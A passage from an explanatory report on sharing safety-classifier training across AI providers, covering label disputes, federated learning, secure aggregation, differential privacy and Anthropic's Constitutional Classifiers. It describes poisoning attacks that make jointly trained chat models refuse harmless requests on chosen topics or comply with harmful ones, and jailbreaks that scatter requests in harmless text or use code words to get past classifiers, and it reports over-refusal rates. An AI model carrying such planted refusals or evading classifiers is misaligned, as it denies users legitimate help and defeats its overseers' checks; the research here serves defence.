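The pool records the post as harmless by majority vote. A classifier trained on that label will let the post through in all three countries, although most labellers in B and C objected to it. The label also does not record the disagreement, so a later reviewer has no reason to check the post again.

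Keeping all 100 labels in the training set preserves the dispute but does not resolve it. The average loss for a score p is then

−0.23 ln p − 0.77 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.23. A score of 0.23 falls below any likely threshold, so the classifier still lets the post through everywhere.

The operator could give each country equal weight. The average of the three shares is then 53%, so the post is labelled hateful and A's users lose a post that 90% of A's labellers accepted. The majority vote can also work against small countries. If A considered a joke about its national hero hateful and B and C did not, the majority vote would suppress the joke in B and C as well. No choice of weights fixes this if each post must have the same label in every country.

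### Labels by country, descriptions and written policies

**Labels by country.** Developers can store the labels from A, B and C separately and train a classifier that takes the country as an input. For the post above, it could learn scores of about 0.10, 0.80 and 0.70. This is the simplest way to preserve the labellers' judgments, but it leaves little data for each country. With seven "hateful" labels out of ten, the true share of labellers in country C who consider the post hateful could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Someone must also decide which country applies when a Mexican living in Germany writes to an American company's chatbot.

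Contributors can describe what a message contains and let each recipient decide whether it counts as terrorist content or hate speech. For example, displaying a swastika is usually a crime in Germany, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art, but is usually lawful in the United States. A contributor could write "shows a swastika, in a history lesson, with no praise for the Nazis", and companies in both countries could use that description. GIFCT's labels for types of behaviour and Lantern's tags are partly descriptive in this way.

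Descriptions help most when they record only what a reviewer can see. A reviewer can check "calls for violence against a named group" fairly easily, but "glorifies terrorism" is again a verdict rather than a description. Detailed descriptions take longer to write, and labellers who miss a reference to Harlem or Cologne will leave out the detail that a reviewer in another country needs.

**Written policies.** Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (released in 2025), take a written policy as input along with each message and assess whether the message breaks it. A company can change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. A pool could store a message with several policies and the verdict under each. The disputed post would then provide three consistent training examples instead of one with contradictory labels.

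Processing the policy along with each message makes checks more expensive, which matters to a provider that checks millions of messages. The model may also rely on what it learned in training when the policy is vague. Lee and colleagues found that language models had difficulty when asked to judge posts as people in a given country would. A policy that spells out the rule gives a model much more information than a country's name does, so this result is a reason to test the approach rather than abandon it.

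Descriptions seem the best of the three for a pool to store, because recipients can apply them to rules that did not exist when the contributor wrote the descriptions. Labels from local people would still be needed to test whether a recipient's classifier, with or without a written policy, gives sensible results in each country. The narrowest categories, such as footage from a known attack, can probably keep a single label.

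### When a government's label enters the pool

Disagreements over labels are hardest to resolve when one side is a government that can enforce its view. Suppose a government declares a peaceful opposition movement a terrorist organisation. A social media company with an office in that country starts removing the movement's posters to protect its staff, and shares their hashes with the label "glorifying terrorism". A platform abroad finds a match on the account of an exiled supporter. Its reviewer doesn't know the movement, trusts the label and removes the poster.

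If the company contributed 2,000 posts with the movement's slogan to a training pool, all labelled "extremism", a classifier could learn to treat the slogan itself as a sign of abuse. It might then also flag journalists who report on the movement and users who ask a chatbot about its history. Checks designed to catch poisoning by an intruder might miss the problem, because no contributor would have lied about its decisions.

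Official lists can also change quickly. The Trump administration designated at least 25 new foreign terrorist organisations in about a year, according to a 2026 Combating Terrorism Center interview with GIFCT's director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink (*A View from the CT Foxhole*). When asked how GIFCT members were responding, Fink said they had always dealt with differing national lists and that GIFCT's labels for behaviour did not depend on who the perpetrator was.

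That flexibility addresses the complaint about ideology but weakens a protection. The UN list was narrow, but no single government could add its opponents to it. A behavioural category can be applied to any movement, including one that has done nothing more than annoy a government, and protection then depends on the judgement of the company applying it.

Governments can influence that judgement without direct access to the database. The Global Network Initiative cites "trusted flaggers" under the EU's Digital Services Act, which are official or expert bodies whose reports platforms must handle first. Ireland's central bank is a trusted flagger for financial scams. Such a body may know far more about its subject than a moderator, so a pool that refused all official reports would lose valuable information. The pool could instead treat these reports as leads to check, as Lantern's members do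 with signals.

Each label should also come with the reason for the original removal, such as the company's own rules, a court order or a government request. The operator could then exclude from the shared training set anything that a company removed only because local law required it. This would catch the posters in the example if the company reported its reason honestly. But a company under pressure might rewrite its own rules to match the government's list, and the recorded reason would then be the company's rules.

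Having a contributor in another country independently review such cases would help, though less if the two governments were allies with similar lists. The operator can also look for surges of labels that mention one party, flag or slogan. It can add lawful protest, satire and news reports from the countries concerned to its test messages.

Further suggestions from the Global Network Initiative's discussion included blocking bulk downloads, letting users challenge wrongful removals, and publishing the conditions under which an operator accepts or rejects government requests. Publishing those conditions would matter especially for a pool of misuse logs, because a state that obtained the logs could read what its critics had asked a chatbot, whereas GIFCT's hashes would reveal only which pictures companies had removed.

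## Training without exchanging logs

GIFCT's members share hashes, which leaves the original files with the company that found them but gives a safety classifier no text to learn from. Federated learning is meant to train a classifier on conversations without moving them. Providers can also generate training examples from written rules and so avoid using most real conversations.

### One round with three providers

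McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed federated learning for phones, which hold photos and messages that people may not want to upload. With three AI providers, A, B and C, one round of training would work like this:

1. An operator sends all three providers the same classifier.
2. Each provider trains it briefly on its own labelled messages.
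3. Each provider returns its new weights and the number of examples it used.
4. The operator averages the weights and sends out the result for the next round.

The averaging formula is

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ,

where wₖ stands for the weights from provider k, nₖ is its number of examples, and n is the total. Here is the calculation for a single weight that starts the round at 0.50:

| Provider | Examples | Weight after local training | Change | Share of examples | Contribution |
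|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6,000 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 60% | +0.06 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 30% | −0.03 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 10% | +0.04 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 100% | +0.07 |

The new weight is 0.57. A real classifier has millions or billions of weights, and training takes many rounds.

The providers have to start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two small handwritten-digit classifiers that had started from different random weights, and the resulting model was much worse than either. When the two had started from the same weights, the averaged model was better than both.

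The operator also has to trust the number of examples that each provider reports. If C claimed 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, it would control 92% of the average. The limit on each contributor's share recommended earlier against poisoning would prevent this.

### What stays at home and what leaks

Each provider keeps the messages, labels and account details it collected, so someone who broke into the operator's computers would not find everyone's logs there. But the operator loses most of the checks described in earlier sections. It can't notice that two contributors label the same message differently, count copied labels as one, or have a native speaker read a sample. Each provider has to check its own labels, and the others have to trust the results. The operator can still test the finished classifier on each subject and language.

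The updates can reveal what was in the messages. In the simplest case, the classifier has one weight for each word. Training changes only the weights of words that occur in the messages, so the update can reveal exactly which words users typed, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out. If the weights for a rare surname and an illness both change, the operator has learned something about a flagged user.

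Language models mix the effects of many words in each training update, which makes the original text harder to recover but not impossible. Feng, Chegne and Ma (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, recovered up to 92.9% of the private training text from such updates. *TIGER* (2026) notes that some earlier attacks are sensitive to small numerical disturbances, so the risk may be higher than their failures suggest.

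### Hiding each update in a total

Secure aggregation lets the operator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Using the contributions from the example above:

| Provider | True contribution | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
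|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +0.06 | +5.21 | +2.40 | | 7.67 |
| B | −0.03 | −5.21 | | +8.13 | 2.89 |
| C | +0.04 | | −2.40 | −8.13 | −10.49 |
| Total | +0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The operator receives only the last column, but the masks cancel in the total, so the operator still gets the correct 0.07. In practice, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains, each pair agrees on a short secret key and expands it into a mask for every weight. The arithmetic also wraps round at a large number, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the true one.

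If C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks, A's and B's masks no longer cancel. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes this case for three users, where the remaining two help the server reconstruct the missing masks. A dishonest server could exploit this by pretending that C had dropped out, obtaining C's masks, and then unmasking C's update when it arrived late. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) prevents this by giving each user an additional private mask. The other users will help remove either C's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

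Secure aggregation protects each participant much less when three companies take part than when thousands of phones do, because a participant can subtract its own contribution from the total. If the total for companies A, B and C is 0.07 and B contributed −0.03, B can work out that A and C together contributed 0.10. If C drops out, the total covers only A and B, so B can work out A's exact contribution.

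Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* that a participant can recover other participants' training sentences word for word. The attacker subtracted its own share from the published average and recovered up to 80.2% of the others' sentences, with no false recoveries. Each time it identified some sentences, it removed their effect from the average, which made others easier to find. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the attacker uses only the total that every participant receives.

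The experiment's conditions favoured the attacker. The participants updated all the model's weights, shared their results after a single training step, and trained the model to predict text. A safety classifier should reveal less if it is trained only to predict labels, with lightweight fine-tuning and several training steps between updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) identifies the underlying gap, which is that earlier work on secure aggregation did not protect the published total with differential privacy (explained below).

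### Why robust aggregation conflicts with secrecy

One malicious participant can move a plain average by any amount. If four providers send changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 and a fifth sends 5.00, the average is 1.08. Robust aggregation limits the damage. The median of the five is 0.11, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another method, Krum, selects the update closest to most of the others.

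Robust aggregation methods need to see the individual updates, as *DSFL* (2025) notes, but secure aggregation hides them. In the masked example, the operator sees 7.67, 2.89 and −10.49. The median, 2.89, is meaningless, and C looks like an outlier although its true contribution, 0.04, was ordinary. If C had contributed 50, the masked number would have looked just as random. *FORTA* (2025) calls combining robustness with secure aggregation a fundamental challenge, and *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is still unclear whether robust methods are compatible with existing forms of secure aggregation.

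Researchers have tried several compromises:

- **Comparing distances.** *FORTA* describes systems that let the server measure how far apart the hidden updates are, exclude the outliers and add up the rest. The server never reads an update but does learn which ones are alike.
- **Comparing groups.** *Giskard* (2026) describes a system called SHARE, which secretly adds up the updates within random groups and then compares the group averages. With nine providers in three groups, discarding a poisoned group also discards the work of two honest providers. With three providers, each group would have one member and hide nothing.
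- **Checking hidden updates against simple rules.** A limit on size would stop an update of 50. It would not stop a malicious update of normal size.
- **Counting votes.** In *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), each participant reduces every number in its update to +1 or −1 and encrypts it. The server can add the votes without decrypting them individually.

The last idea is attractive because the median of a set of +1s and −1s is the majority vote, which the server can work out from the total. Each participant gets only one vote on each weight, however extreme its update. With three providers, though, a total of +3 or −3 still reveals how each one voted.

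These methods could reveal less if each participant added noise, but *Giskard* cites work in which combining such noise with robust aggregation sharply reduced accuracy.

### What malicious participants achieved

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested whether a few participants could make a jointly trained chat model refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic. The topics tested were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With 10% of participants malicious, the model refused 58.75% of requests about the chosen topic when those participants changed only their training data, and 66.25% when they also changed how they trained. It refused fewer than 10% of requests on other topics, and its helpfulness and safety scores hardly changed.

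When two of the ten participants were malicious, the model refused 95% of requests about the Democratic Party. Four defences, including a version of Krum, only reduced the refusal rate to between 91% and 94%. The malicious updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were, which made them hard to detect by looking for outliers. According to the researchers, refusing these requests is a small change for a model that already refuses some others.

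A safety classifier might have a similar weakness, since it already labels some messages unsafe and an attacker would only need to make it apply that label to a new subject. The poisoned jailbreak detectors discussed earlier suggest the same, although their training was centralized.

Mohammad and Bayazıt report much better results for robust methods. They measured accuracy with different shares of malicious participants, and how often a planted trigger caused the attacker's chosen error.

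| Method | Accuracy, 5% malicious | Accuracy, 10% malicious | Accuracy, 20% malicious | Trigger worked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 97.1% | 94.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| Averaging with Krum | 97.8% | 96.1% | 92.7% | 23.4% |
| SafeLM | 98.1% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 6.8% |

The paper calls this task harmful content detection, but its dataset, CIC-IDS2017, consists of network traffic recorded for detecting computer intrusions. The results may not apply to abusive messages. Overall accuracy would also not reveal the kind of narrow damage described earlier.

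Two further studies trained chat models and measured whether malicious participants could make them comply with harmful requests. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, found that the attack reduced a model's safety rate by as much as 70%, and that existing defences regained at most four percentage points. Fine-tuning the combined model afterwards on generated safe examples regained up to 69 points. This repair does not require inspecting individual updates, so an operator could use it with secure aggregation.

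The repair would probably work less well against false alarms on a topic the operator had not thought to include. When Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on harmless examples about cricket, an unrelated topic, the model still refused 19% to 27% of requests about the targets.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave honest participants real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat, and trained a small detector in advance to recognise malicious updates. In one setting with LMSYS-Chat-1M, 30% of the participants were malicious. On a rule-based safety test, the model scored 51.7 out of 100 with plain averaging, 60.2 with a version of Krum and 51.5 with a trimmed mean. With versions of the detector, it scored between 84 and 92, about the same as without an attack.

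The detector has to see each participant's update, which again conflicts with secure aggregation. It also works poorly on models other than the one it was trained for. The operator needs examples of malicious updates to train it, so it might miss attacks unlike those examples.

The researchers in all four studies simulated the participants, and none trained a safety classifier across real companies. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that research had so far focused on whether language models could be trained jointly at all.

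### What differential privacy promises

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what to the total, while differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the total or from the finished classifier. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The training includes random noise, so the same data can produce different classifiers. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε), apart from a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

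The guarantee directly limits membership inference. At a false positive rate of 5%, and ignoring δ, an attacker can correctly identify at most 5.5% of the training records if ε is 0.1, and at most 14% if ε is 1. Hughes and colleagues recovered 19% of distress conversations at the same false positive rate from classifiers trained without this protection. If ε is 3, the limit is 95%, which guarantees very little protection, although actual attacks may identify far fewer records.

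### How noisy training works

Developers usually obtain the guarantee by changing how the classifier learns. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. Noisy gradient training adds two steps. It first shrinks any gradient gᵢ that is longer than a fixed limit C:

ĝᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).

It then adds up the shortened gradients from a batch of B examples, adds random noise, and divides by B:

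(Σ ĝᵢ + noise) / B.

The noise has a standard deviation of σC for each weight. Because no example can contribute more than C, noise of that size can hide whether any one example was used. Each batch weakens the protection, so ε grows as training continues. This noise is built into the classifier, so it still protects people if a recipient gets a copy of the weights, unlike noise that a provider adds to a finished classifier's scores.

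In federated learning, each provider could add enough noise to protect its own update, but this would make the combined classifier less accurate. With secure aggregation, each provider can add less noise, as long as the total is enough. Because a provider can subtract its own noise from the total, three providers would each need to add somewhat more than a third of the required amount.

### Protecting a record or a person

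The guarantee defined above applies to one record at a time. Someone who sent 20 flagged messages has 20 records in the training data, and the guarantee for all 20 together is much weaker. If ε is 0.5 for one record, it is 10 for 20 records, and exp(10) is about 22,000. The developer could therefore truthfully report an ε of 0.5 even though this person has almost no guaranteed protection.

A provider can protect individual users by computing one gradient from all of a user's messages and applying the limit C to it. This is simple when the participants are phones, because each phone usually belongs to one person. An AI provider's update covers thousands of people, so the provider has to apply the limit to each user's gradient before combining the gradients. Protecting a provider's whole contribution would require far too much noise, since with three equal providers each one supplies a third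 of the data.

Someone with accounts at A and B would still count as two people. The providers could correct this by comparing their lists of flagged users, but that would expose the information they were trying to protect, so it seems better to accept the weaker guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't treat a victim named by several users as one person, because the limit applies to the people who wrote the messages.

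### Why rare abuse loses most

Noise obscures rare examples more than common ones. Suppose a batch has 200 examples of a familiar scam and one of a new kind of abuse. If C is the clipping limit for each example, the scam examples can together contribute up to 200C to the update, while the new example can contribute at most C. With a noise multiplier σ of 1, the noise added for each weight is about as large as the new example's entire contribution.

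A better training method can't remove this problem completely, because the guarantee itself limits how much a classifier can learn from one record. Suppose a classifier trained without a certain jailbreak has a 1% chance of learning to catch similar attacks. If ε is 1, adding the jailbreak to the training data can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. With five independent examples, the guarantee no longer sets a useful limit, but practical methods may need many more.

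Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the classifier, which is awkward for a pool whose main purpose is to collect rare abuse. It would also rule out the usual form of Rapid Response, because 1,000 variants of one jailbreak all derive from one record and would have to share its limit. Contributors could instead remove personal details from new jailbreaks by hand, train on them without noise, and keep differential privacy for conversations about people's lives.

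In *SafeLM*, differential privacy reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 93.8%, with ε at 1 and δ at 0.00001. This was measured on the same network data as the poisoning results, so it is only a rough guide to how much accuracy would fall for messages. The paper also reports that this method took 341 rounds to reach 98% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a final accuracy of 93.8%. For text, Mohammad and Bayazıt cite a marked drop in how well language models predict words when ε is below 3.

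Overall accuracy can also hide a failure on rare abuse, so anyone testing such a classifier should measure each rare category separately.

### Generating examples from written rules

Providers can avoid many of these problems by training on synthetic conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company began with a "constitution", a written list of harmful subjects, such as buying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry.

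The researchers used a language model without safety training to write requests and replies for each subject. They then translated and paraphrased these, added known jailbreak techniques and generated new attacks. They also added harmless queries collected from contractors, not from Anthropic's users. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies as they were generated, so the system could stop a harmful reply partway through.

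Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten prohibited questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 or more hours, but none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype they were attacking also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in practice.

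The researchers then expanded the harmless list, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers to block chemical-weapons content. This version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Wrong refusals rose more on chemistry questions, which most closely resemble the prohibited material.

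### A cheaper system in two stages

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the earlier system by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model reply in code words. The researchers therefore tested a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. To save money, they had a cheap classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

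The first stage of the final system is a probe, a simple calculation that takes little compute because it uses numbers the chatbot has already produced while writing its reply. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The table compares four versions of the system. In it, a "serious weakness" is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

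| System | Added computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier system | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply read together | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower compute overhead. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% for the new system, which is consistent with 3.5% of the earlier system's 23.7% overhead.

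Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic without acting on the flags, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall seems to come from other changes in the classifiers or in how refusals were measured.

The evidence that the final system is more secure is also limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, whereas at the earlier system's rate they would have found three or four. That is encouraging, but with so few weaknesses, chance could explain much of the difference.

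### What generated examples miss

A written rule can only cover abuse its author has thought of. Real logs contain new scams, current slang, spelling mistakes and requests that users develop over several days. They also show which harmless messages people send most often. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

Rules about weapons are also relatively easy to write. A detailed request to purify a restricted chemical is suspicious whoever sends it, but the parcel message could come from a fraudster or a trainer. Generating thousands of such messages with a model wouldn't settle which label is right. Neither study tested fraud, hate speech or self-harm.

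Real conversations still enter the process at several points. Both studies set thresholds using WildChat and measured refusals on traffic from Anthropic's users. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people who were hired to attack the system and whose attempts had not gone into training. When a new jailbreak appears in a provider's logs, staff can add its technique to the generating process without copying the user's message.

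Several providers could pool rules and descriptions of new techniques, and each could generate its own examples. This would expose no flagged user directly. Contributors could also read a suspicious rule before using it, which is much easier than finding a malicious change among billions of weights. A bad rule could still do a lot of damage. If someone listed every request for a delivery message as fraud, the model would generate thousands of wrongly labelled examples.

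Small providers may not have a model that will write harmful training examples, and sending them the examples would spread dangerous instructions. A larger provider could instead train a classifier on examples it generates and share only the classifier. Each recipient could then test it on its own logs and return only the number of errors in each category and language. The larger provider would learn from these counts where real conversations differed from the generated examples, without seeing the conversations.
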